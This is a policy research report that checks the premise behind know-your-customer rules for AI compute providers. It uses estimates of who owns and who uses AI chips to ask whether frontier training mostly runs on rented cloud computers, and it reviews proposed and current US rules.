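# Is frontier AI trained on rented cloud computers? Testing a premise of customer checks at compute providers

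## The claim, and what would make it true

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer really is before or while serving them. Banks have had to do this for decades. Since 2023, a few researchers, Microsoft and the US Department of Commerce have each proposed similar checks for compute providers, meaning firms that supply large amounts of computing power for AI work, whether to outside customers or to their own teams. A government could then ask the companies that own the machines who is building the most powerful AI models.

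The case for customer checks at compute providers depends on the premise that developers of the most advanced models mostly rent their machines from a few large cloud companies, which would then be well placed to see who is doing what. If the developers own their machines, there may be no customer to check. Proponents have usually stated this premise in a sentence or two and gone on to the design of the rules.

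### What a training run needs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as a very large table of numbers, called parameters, whose initial values aren't useful. Chips run a batch of text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, calculate how to change each parameter to reduce that error, and make the changes. They repeat this many thousands of times over weeks or months.

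Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, and the model would not fit in the chip's memory, so developers split the work over many chips. These chips must exchange partial results at each step before starting the next. Slow links between them leave expensive hardware idle, so their location matters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues for regulating AI through compute providers, treats having the chips in the same place as a requirement of current technology. It describes sites with tens of thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adds that developers prefer one large linked cluster to the same chips spread over several data centers.

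The number of chips follows from a division:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × running time)

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run achieves a third of that speed, 10^25 operations take about 8.3 million chip-hours, or some 3,900 H100s running for 90 days. Ten times the computation in the same 90 days takes about 39,000 H100s.

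This report uses that figure of 10^25 operations as its working threshold for a "frontier" training run. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the computation used for GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) or Claude 2 (Anthropic's, of the same year), and outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25 as the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. No known run before GPT-4 reached the threshold, so for 2020 to 2022 "frontier" means the largest runs of each year. The threshold is low for 2026, since the biggest runs had already passed 10^26 in 2025. A low threshold includes developers with less money, who are probably more likely to rent, so any bias it introduces favours the premise.

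### What a check would involve

Egan and Heim took their model from banking. Above the threshold, a provider would collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over the company or hold at least 25 percent of it, and check all of this against government registries. It would ask broadly what the computing power was for and whether the customer was subletting any of it. It would then monitor the volume of use, report customers who fit a government-defined high-risk profile, and keep records of whom it had served or refused.

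The provider can do all of this without reading the customer's code or data, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours multiplied by the speed of the chip give a ceiling on the operations performed. Egan and Heim suggest issuing warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and ending access at 100 percent if the provider still hasn't identified the customer. They expect providers to know about most of these orders already, since an order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team.

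They concede that the ceiling is loose. Developers run experiments before and around the final run, so their total use may be two to four times the final run's computation. Providers also cannot easily tell training from inference (running a finished model), which can use just as many chips.

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do more than identify their customers. Providers would also secure developers' models against theft, keep records of use, verify some of what developers tell regulators, and in some cases enforce the rules by withdrawing access.

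### The premise in its proponents' words

Egan and Heim write that AI needs so much computing power that running a private data center is "impractical for most AI designers and operators", and that the compute provider is a cloud company in the majority of cases for AI development. Both statements are about AI developers in general, but by Egan and Heim's own account, the scheme would have covered only a handful of models when they wrote. The companies behind those models are the richest in the field, so owning data centers is least impractical for them. Most AI development could therefore run on cloud companies' computers even if most frontier development does not, and Egan and Heim give no figures for the frontier alone.

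Heim and colleagues, writing five months later, are more guarded. They write that developers "often access large-scale compute through models like" infrastructure as a service, which means renting raw computing power over the internet. "Often" doesn't commit them to a particular share. They also write that the most advanced AI research is "currently being conducted at or with these hyperscalers". The phrase "at or with" covers both companies training their own models in their own data centers and developers using a partner's machines. Their examples of partnerships are OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google.

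Their list of hyperscalers is also wide. It has nine names, among them Apple and Meta, neither of which is mainly a seller of cloud services. (From here on, "hyperscaler" means the five largest US owners of AI chips: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.)

The popular version in policy discussion, that most frontier training happens on rented machines, is much stronger than the careful version, that it happens at or with hyperscalers. If Google and Meta did nine-tenths of a year's frontier training in their own data centers and a start-up did the rest on Amazon's chips, all of it would have taken place at or with hyperscalers, but nine-tenths would have involved no rental. Evidence about Google's own machines can therefore refute the popular version without weakening the careful one.

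The two papers also treat in-house training differently. Egan and Heim leave it open. They suggest that large technology companies might monitor and record their own use, but they ask for further research and think a president would probably have to grant new legal authority before a scheme could cover it. Heim and colleagues include in-house training by definition. They prefer "compute provider" to "cloud" because it includes firms like Meta that mostly supply themselves, and they look at the legal entity, not the individual data center. They insist that a company should not escape by labelling its use "internal provisions" or declining to call itself a customer.

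### Four claims that can fail separately

The popular version contains four claims: few parties own the computing power behind frontier training, those owners are large cloud companies, the owners and the developers are separate parties, and all this will remain so. Each claim can be false while the others hold, and each would weaken a customer check in a different way if it were false.

Customer checks would be harder to run if many companies owned the computers. Egan and Heim expect the burden to fall on a small number of customers at a small number of US providers, and Heim and colleagues point out that there are far fewer capable providers than banks. With scattered ownership, a developer could split a project among several providers and stay under the threshold at each. Bank customers did this to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit on cash, a practice known as structuring. Providers could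 catch it by sharing information, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. The need for one tightly linked cluster offers some protection against splitting, as long as that need lasts. Enforcement would also be harder with many owners. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

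If the owners are few but are not large cloud companies, the damage depends on who they are. Some may be neoclouds, which are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They still have customers, and a law can bind them as it binds Amazon, but they may have smaller compliance departments and may not be among the firms whose resources and goodwill Egan and Heim were counting on. A leasing company that owns the chips but never operates them is a worse case because it has no usage records to inspect. A law may not reach a foreign owner at all.

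The case for customer checks depends most on the compute provider and the AI developer being separate companies. Heim and colleagues start from the complaint that governments rely on AI companies' own reports, which may not be reliable. A compute provider helps because it is a different company, with its own billing records and the power to cut the customer off. Where the developer owns the computers, governments are again relying on the company's own reports. Heim and colleagues count a company's supply of compute to itself as provision, which brings Google's or Meta's own runs within the rule but doesn't provide an independent check on them. A law can still require such a company to log its large runs, and auditors can test the logs. Customer checks are mainly designed to establish identity, which was never in doubt with companies of that size.

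Providers also vary in how independent they are of their customers. A provider that has invested billions in a customer, or depends on it for much of its revenue, is legally separate but has little incentive to report the customer or cut it off.

Durability matters because rules are slow to make and change. Government can adjust a threshold counted in operations as models grow, and Egan and Heim want it to review the threshold regularly, but adjusting it does not help if developers move from renting computers to owning them. The rule may even slightly encourage that move by placing a burden on renters that owners avoid. Egan and Heim argue that the United States has an interest in AI developers staying on the cloud instead of buying their own hardware, partly because US law reaches cloud companies so easily.

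### Who holds what at a training site

The words "owns" and "rents" are too coarse for modern sites, where half a dozen companies may each hold a part. It helps to separate six layers: the land, the building, the power supply, the chips, the operation (running the machines day to day and granting access to them), and the user (the AI developer whose work runs on them). Below, "chip owner" means the company that holds title to the chips, regardless of who owns the land.

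Most large-scale AI computing fits one of six arrangements. The table gives the typical form of each, and real sites deviate.

| Arrangement | Land, building, power | Chips | Operation | User | Separate customer to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company | Many customers, by the hour | Yes |
| Reserved cluster | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company | One customer, for months or years | Yes, under a negotiated contract |
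| Single-tenant campus | Often a specialist builder | Cloud company or neocloud | Usually the chip owner | One AI developer | Yes, but only one, usually known before the chips arrive |
| Leased chips in a rented building | Landlord | Leasing or finance company | AI developer | The same developer | A lessee exists, but nobody sells it computing |
| Fully owned site | AI developer or its parent | AI developer or its parent | AI developer or its parent | The same developer | No |
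| State facility | Public body | Public body | Public body or contractor | Researchers, agencies, some firms | Yes for outside users; no when the state trains for itself |

A customer check applies at the operation layer, because the operator holds the usage records and can end access. In both ordinary cloud rental and reserved clusters, one company owns and operates the chips and a different one uses them. The 2023 and 2024 papers mainly describe this arrangement. An identity check would reveal most in ordinary rental, where a stranger can open an account, but a frontier run is least likely to happen there. A reserved cluster suits a frontier run much better, and its provider has already negotiated with the customer at length.

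On a single-tenant campus, such as the one in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, the tenant is legally a customer, but everyone already knows who it is, so asking for its certificate of incorporation adds nothing. The provider's records of use might still be worth having. Heim and colleagues also argue that working through providers saves the regulator effort because each provider typically serves several AI firms. That argument does not apply to a site with one tenant. The threat to cut off access is also not very credible when the tenant pays for the entire site.

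For a regulator, leasing chips and housing them in a rented building is quite different from renting cloud computers. The landlord supplies the building and electricity, the leasing company supplies the hardware on credit, and the developer runs everything. Both suppliers could verify who their customer is, and a lender probably does so anyway, but neither sees how many chip-hours the developer uses. Egan and Heim thought regulators would probably need additional legal authority to cover hardware providers, as they would to cover in-house use.

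A neocloud may rent a cluster to a hyperscaler, which uses it to serve an AI developer. The neocloud's customer check would then identify the hyperscaler but not the developer, which is why Egan and Heim would have providers ask about subletting. The share of frontier training that is "rented" can also depend on which link in this chain one counts.

### Where US law stands

At the beginning of December 2026, US law contains only part of what the proponents asked for. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the measure as proposed and not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).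 An export-control rule on remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centers did take effect on 19 November 2026.

The November rule comes from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that the supplier knows will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers must collect records of the data center's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and a data center that cannot or will not provide them raises a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of that size would need about fifteen months to complete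 a run of 10^25 operations, so the rule applies well below the scale of frontier training.

BIS has also had to decide when a user counts as an owner. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an older provision under which a restricted company that takes more than half of a data center's computing power remotely can trigger the license requirement. This in effect treats the tenant of a single-tenant campus as if it had bought the chips.

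The November rule may not survive in its present form. It is an interim rule, open for comment until January 2027, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that authority. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it has not become law. By the end of November, members of Congress were trying to add chip-export provisions to the annual defense bill, including a ban on remote access to the most advanced chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

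Heim and colleagues had wanted providers to record domestic customers as well, at least those computing at frontier scale. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule covers an American developer that rents chips inside the United States.

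## Who owns the AI chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so outsiders have to estimate. The main public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute. It estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Computing power is measured here in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak 8-bit operations per second.

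### From chip sales to chip owners

The estimate starts from sales, using an earlier database from the same institute that adds up the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from the vendors' revenue, average prices and analysts' reports. When the database came out in January 2026, the total exceeded 15 million H100e, which would need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million.

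Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners. It credits Google with all of Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), because through 2025 Google rented them out but did not sell them. It likewise assigns Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and it assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world total, are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers, some of whom buy through server manufacturers.

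Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually without naming them. For most of 2025 it said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half. Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and "hyperscalers", which Nvidia has also used, to mean those four plus Meta. Analysts at Bloomberg and at the research firm Omdia estimated how much individual companies bought in 2024. Their estimates average about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue for Microsoft, 11 percent for Meta, and 8 percent each for Amazon and Google.

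The researchers had no comparable analysts' figures for 2025, so they adjusted the old ones to fit Nvidia's totals and the companies' capital spending. If Meta had stayed at 11 percent, the share of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending up, so they raised Meta to about 13 percent. They also raised Amazon and Google to about 9 percent each and left Microsoft at 21. With Oracle, the five companies came to more than 55 percent.

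A large buyer's share of the chips is slightly higher than its share of the revenue, because large buyers pay less per chip. Epoch AI multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by a correction:

factor = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. If h is about half and d is 5 to 10 percent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Finally, the researchers run the whole model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, and report the median.

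### Where the error enters

The five hyperscalers' estimated share depends partly on whether Nvidia's "about half" always included Meta. If it did, they would hold closer to 50 percent of Nvidia's chips, rather than the 60 percent that Epoch AI estimates. Nvidia's chips are only part of the world total, so the five companies' share of all AI chips would fall by less than ten points and remain above 60 percent.

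The five companies' combined share is more certain than their individual shares, because Nvidia's disclosures establish it fairly well and crediting a chip to the wrong one of the five does not change it. The individual shares for 2025 are extrapolations, and about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power was added that year, when the total roughly tripled. When Epoch AI tried to estimate 2025 purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 18 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Meta, a few points below the shares it used. Oracle's share is the least certain. The only analyst's figure is Omdia's 125,000 chips for 2024, and the estimate of 7 to 8 percent for 2025 comes largely from Oracle's spending and its remarks to investors.

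*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If everything else stayed the same, using either end of that interval would move the hyperscalers' share only to about 70 or 72 percent. The H100e unit is also rough, since chips with the same peak speed differ in memory and software, but Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for model training, which is the use that matters here. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. Counting them would raise the share slightly.

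The count also includes many chips that had been sold but were not yet running. Vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation takes weeks or months more. Epoch AI guesses that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

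The rise from 63 to 71 percent is less certain than the level. Epoch AI's records of Nvidia chips begin in 2022 but its records of TPUs begin in 2023, so the early figure leaves out older TPUs and probably understates what Google then owned. Nvidia reported that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its figure for the hyperscalers' share of data-center revenue to 53 percent for that quarter. At the end of November 2026, the published series ran only to the last quarter of 2025. If the stock of chips has kept growing at close to its 2025 rate, the 71 percent figure may cover less than half of the chips that now exist.

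"Owner" has a loose meaning here. Epoch AI informally attributes chips to the company that controls them, and warns against using its figures to work out who holds which financial assets. For example, outside investors co-own some of the chips it credits to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A finance company that holds title to leased chips, and so owns them in the strict sense, could therefore be missing from the data. Epoch AI's treatment of rented machines is clearer, because it always credits them to the cloud company and never to the tenant.

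### Why the April figures were lower

In a newsletter post of April 2026, Epoch AI gave a lower figure, saying that the five companies controlled about two-thirds of the world's computing power, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The figure was lower because of a mistake that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April. The researchers had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so they were counted twice, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent.

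This matches the arithmetic, since the five companies' roughly 14.2 million H100e are 68 percent of 21 million and 71 percent of 20 million. The launch announcement is dated 6 April but now gives "over 70%", so Epoch AI evidently revised it later. On 30 April it also added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into China. That should not affect the hyperscalers' share, because Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from sales that Nvidia had credited to its largest customers.

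### The share without Meta or Oracle

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for each hyperscaler. It says Amazon relies on AMD chips, which is probably a mistake for Nvidia, since Epoch AI knows of no large AMD purchases by Amazon. The totals fit the corrected estimate. The table's percentages and last row are calculated from a world total of 20 million.

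| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of world total | Sells cloud computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | Yes |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | Yes |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 13% | Yes |
| Meta | about 2.25 | 11% | No cloud division |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | Yes |
| Chinese companies together | just over 1 | 5% | Some do |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 | 4% | Yes |
| xAI | about 0.55 | 3% | Not in 2025 |
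| Everyone else | about 3.4 | 17% | Many do |

Without Meta, the share falls from 71 to about 60 percent. This is the better figure for the claim that large cloud companies own the chips, because Meta buys them for its own products and models. Excluding Oracle instead gives about 66 percent. Oracle mainly rents out its AI chips, so the only reasons to exclude it are that its numbers are the least reliable and that its business in some ways resembles a neocloud's. Excluding both leaves Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which together own about 55 percent.

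Google is the largest single owner of AI chips, with about a quarter of the world total, and it designed roughly four-fifths of those chips itself. It sells cloud computing and also develops frontier models, so part of its stock is in the same position as Meta's. Excluding all of Google's chips, along with Meta's and Oracle's, would leave Microsoft and Amazon with 30 percent. That excludes too much, since Google rents out a good part of its fleet, but ownership figures don't show where between 30 and 55 percent the right answer lies.

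"Everyone else" in the table covers the chips left over after Epoch AI has counted those of the owners it can estimate. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group, but thinks neoclouds are probably the most important part. They include dozens of firms smaller than CoreWeave, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. The group also includes companies that buy chips for their own AI work, scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories, and many projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning computing capacity that governments outside the United States promote for national reasons. Sovereign AI projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, but companies seem to own most of them, so they overlap with the neoclouds. Some of the chips are probably in China, where Epoch AI estimates that smugglers may have brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e during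 2024 and 2025.

CoreWeave is the exception among the smaller owners because it is a listed company that reports its capacity. It disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate CoreWeave's mix of chips, then checked the estimate against the company's revenue. The estimate implied $4.9 billion for 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

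A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs 39,000 H100s, only 0.2 percent of the world total of 20 million. A company could own that many and hardly show up in these estimates. A rule that applied only to the five hyperscalers would cover most of the world's chips but not that company's.

### Counting cloud regions instead

Another way to find the chips is to look at what cloud companies offer for rent. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded which of five Nvidia chip types were offered in every cloud region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as of October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centers in one area, which a customer picks from a list when renting. The researchers gathered the data from the providers' websites and customer interfaces. They also interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscale cloud companies.

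The researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of these and the United States 22. The newest chips were much more concentrated. Nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Most of the Chinese regions with chips had only the V100, which dates from 2017. The researchers call the 17 countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", and the 13 with only older chips, better suited to running finished models, the "Compute South". They call all other countries, where these six companies rent out no AI chips, the "Compute Desert".

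The study was about which governments could regulate AI through machines on their own territory, and counting regions is a reasonable start for that. But the count is a poor guide to how much computing power anyone has, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. China's lead over the United States in the number of regions is surprising given Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, even allowing for the two years between the figures and for chips that companies keep abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues knew of the problem and asked their interviewees for quantities, but none was willing or able to give any. The count also leaves out Google's TPUs, for practical reasons.

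For the question of who trains frontier models, the larger gap is private clusters. The census includes only regions that any customer can select, so it omits Meta's machines and any cluster that a cloud company has set aside for one developer. It covers ordinary cloud rental, the arrangement least likely to host a frontier run. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say that Meta trained its Llama models on private clusters and that Microsoft spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a cluster for OpenAI. They add that an owner can later open a private cluster to ordinary customers, so the boundary between private clusters and ordinary cloud rental shifts.

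They say they focus on public clouds because much frontier training happens within Google, Microsoft and Amazon and their "compute partnerships" with AI companies. Their list of partners includes Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, so the list mixes renting with in-house training, as Heim and colleagues' wording did.

### What ownership settles

Ownership estimates support the claim that few parties hold the computing power. The seven largest owners in the table have nearly four-fifths of it, and no plausible error in the method is large enough to change that conclusion. The estimates also support, less strongly, the claim that large cloud companies own most of the chips.

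Ownership figures give little indication of whether a customer is using the chips. The same chip in a Google data center may be serving an outside developer this month and Google's own researchers the next. OpenAI and Anthropic have no row in the table because they own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains. A developer can also become a provider. xAI bought the chips in its first large data center, Colossus 1, to develop its own models, and in 2026 agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic, which has rented TPUs from Google, has ordered $21 billion of them and will own some from 2026.

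Companies that own AI chips don't necessarily train AI on them. Hyperscalers rent chips out, use them for their own AI laboratories, and use them to run products such as search and ad ranking. Epoch AI finds it "quite unclear" how these three uses rank in size. The five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what they used to answer users' questions.

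## Who uses the AI chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their computing power, accounted for about 48 percent of the total. Given the errors in the estimates, that share is too close to half to show whether the five developers' computing power was mostly rented or mostly in-house.

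The other three developers belong to companies with large stocks of chips. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | Million H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Owner of most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251 to 2.185 | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
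| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008 to 2.549 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842 to 1.717 | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606 to 1.638 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551 to 0.700 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

Epoch AI counts all the capacity available to a developer for research, training and inference, including idle chips. It leaves out machines that a parent company rents to others, so a TPU that Google rents to Anthropic counts for Anthropic and not for DeepMind. Like the ownership estimates, the intervals come from repeated random draws, and they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI says in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that some of the input ranges involve guesswork.

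### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, and an expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the researchers converted gigawatts into numbers of chips.

They first had to decide what kind of power OpenAI meant. They put a 90 percent chance on IT power, which is the peak draw of the computers alone, and 10 percent on the draw of the whole site, including cooling. If OpenAI meant the whole site, it would have had just over 1 million H100e, which they consider surprisingly low. After small allowances for rounding and reporting error, their central estimate of IT power is 1,950 megawatts.

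The number of chips this power could supply depends on their age. OpenAI mostly rents on contracts lasting several years, so the researchers assume that it keeps its older chips and that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia sold at the time, with a delay of about one quarter for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts once its server and other computing equipment are included, so a megawatt supplies some 690 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. With roughly three of the older chips for every two of the newer, the average is 945 H100e per megawatt:

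1,950 megawatts × 945 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.84 million H100e

The full model gives 1.74 million. That is lower, probably because the model also includes some A100s, an even older chip that does less work per watt.

The researchers checked this against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which according to press reports was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the rate of spending at the end of 2025 by the hourly price of chips gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached about $24 billion a year by that December, or about $1.70 per H100e-hour. That price is reasonable, since published prices for long contracts in 2025 were around $1.30 to $1.60.

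The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000. The power figures are OpenAI's own, and press reports of its spending rely at least partly on documents it gave investors, so neither method is fully independent of OpenAI. Nvidia's latest annual report provides some outside support for the claim that OpenAI rents. It mentions an "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

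### How good the other four estimates are

Epoch AI bases its Anthropic figure on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A competitor's estimate could be biased, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also estimates that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than Anthropic's other chips. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the Anthropic figure by only 15 percent.

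The known details of individual sites fit the total. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 more probably served Anthropic too, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs. Its reported cloud bill fits less well. The bill was $6.8 billion in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's, although according to the memo Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

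The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain. Epoch AI knows roughly how many chips each company owns, but neither company discloses how many go to its AI laboratory. Epoch AI therefore makes an informed guess that the laboratory gets a little under half of the chips at Google and about half at Meta.

SpaceXAI is the easiest case because most of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which together had about 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the company's total at 615,000 in its announcement and 635,000 in its documentation. The difference is too small to affect what follows.

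### The rented share

The share of the two renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the total for the five developers is:

(1.743 + 1.190) ÷ (1.743 + 1.583 + 1.190 + 0.996 + 0.615) = 2.933 ÷ 6.127 = 48 percent

A crude way to find the range is to take the lowest plausible figures for the two renters and the highest for the other three, and then the reverse:

lowest: (1.251 + 0.842) ÷ (1.251 + 0.842 + 2.549 + 1.638 + 0.700) = 2.093 ÷ 6.980 = 30 percent

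highest: (2.185 + 1.717) ÷ (2.185 + 1.717 + 1.008 + 0.606 + 0.551) = 3.902 ÷ 6.067 = 64 percent

The true interval is narrower, because five separate estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the worst direction. If the errors were independent, a 90 percent interval would run from roughly 39 to 56 percent. They are not quite independent. For example, Epoch AI discounts both Google's and Meta's chips for installation delays, so if it has misjudged the delay, both figures are wrong in the same direction. Any reasonable interval includes 50 percent.

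Small changes in the accounting can move the central figure for the rented share across 50 percent. The calculation treats everything that Meta and SpaceXAI used as in-house, but Epoch AI estimates that Meta was renting about 91,000 H100e and that SpaceXAI had about 61,000 in rented capacity and minor sites. Counting both amounts as rented raises the share to 50 percent. But matching Anthropic's computing power to its cloud bill would lower that power to about 0.73 million H100e and the rented share to 44 percent.

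Another difficulty is that cloud companies run the renters' models for their own customers. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on machines that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves these machines out but counts the equivalent ones for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. Including Microsoft's machines might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25 percent, which would take the rented share to 51 percent. It isn't clear that they should count, since a customer check on OpenAI would yield no information from computers that Microsoft operates for its own customers.

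The rented share may already have passed half in 2026. In May, SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which moved about 276,000 H100e from in-house to rented use. Applying that contract alone to the end-of-2025 figures would raise the rented share from 48 to 52 percent. Renters' spending on compute is also growing quickly, though the data don't include a comparison with Google or Meta. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

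### Developers outside the five

The five are the US developers that Epoch AI believes had the most computing power. Epoch AI says the selection reflects the progress of its research so far and that leading Chinese laboratories would also qualify as frontier developers. If Chinese AI developers had used all of the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned, the rented share would be about 55 percent with all of it rented and 41 percent with all of it owned by the developers. Both cases are extreme, because Chinese companies also use their chips for search, shopping and advertising. As another indication of scale, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

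Microsoft and Amazon are missing too. Both develop their own large models, and Epoch AI says it doesn't know how much computing power they use for this. Whatever they use would count as in-house. Including smaller Western developers would mostly add to the rented total, though probably not by much.

### Final runs, experiments and serving customers

The 48 percent is a share of the developers' chip capacity across all uses. The usual proposals for customer checks concern the final training run, which produces the released model and uses only a small part of this capacity.

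The most detailed breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also expected to record $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full cost of research computing at $2 billion and total research and development, including training, at $5 billion.

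It then estimated what the final runs had cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. All the final runs together, including those for GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of spending on research and development computing and 7 percent of spending on all computing. The other $4.5 billion for research and development computing went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

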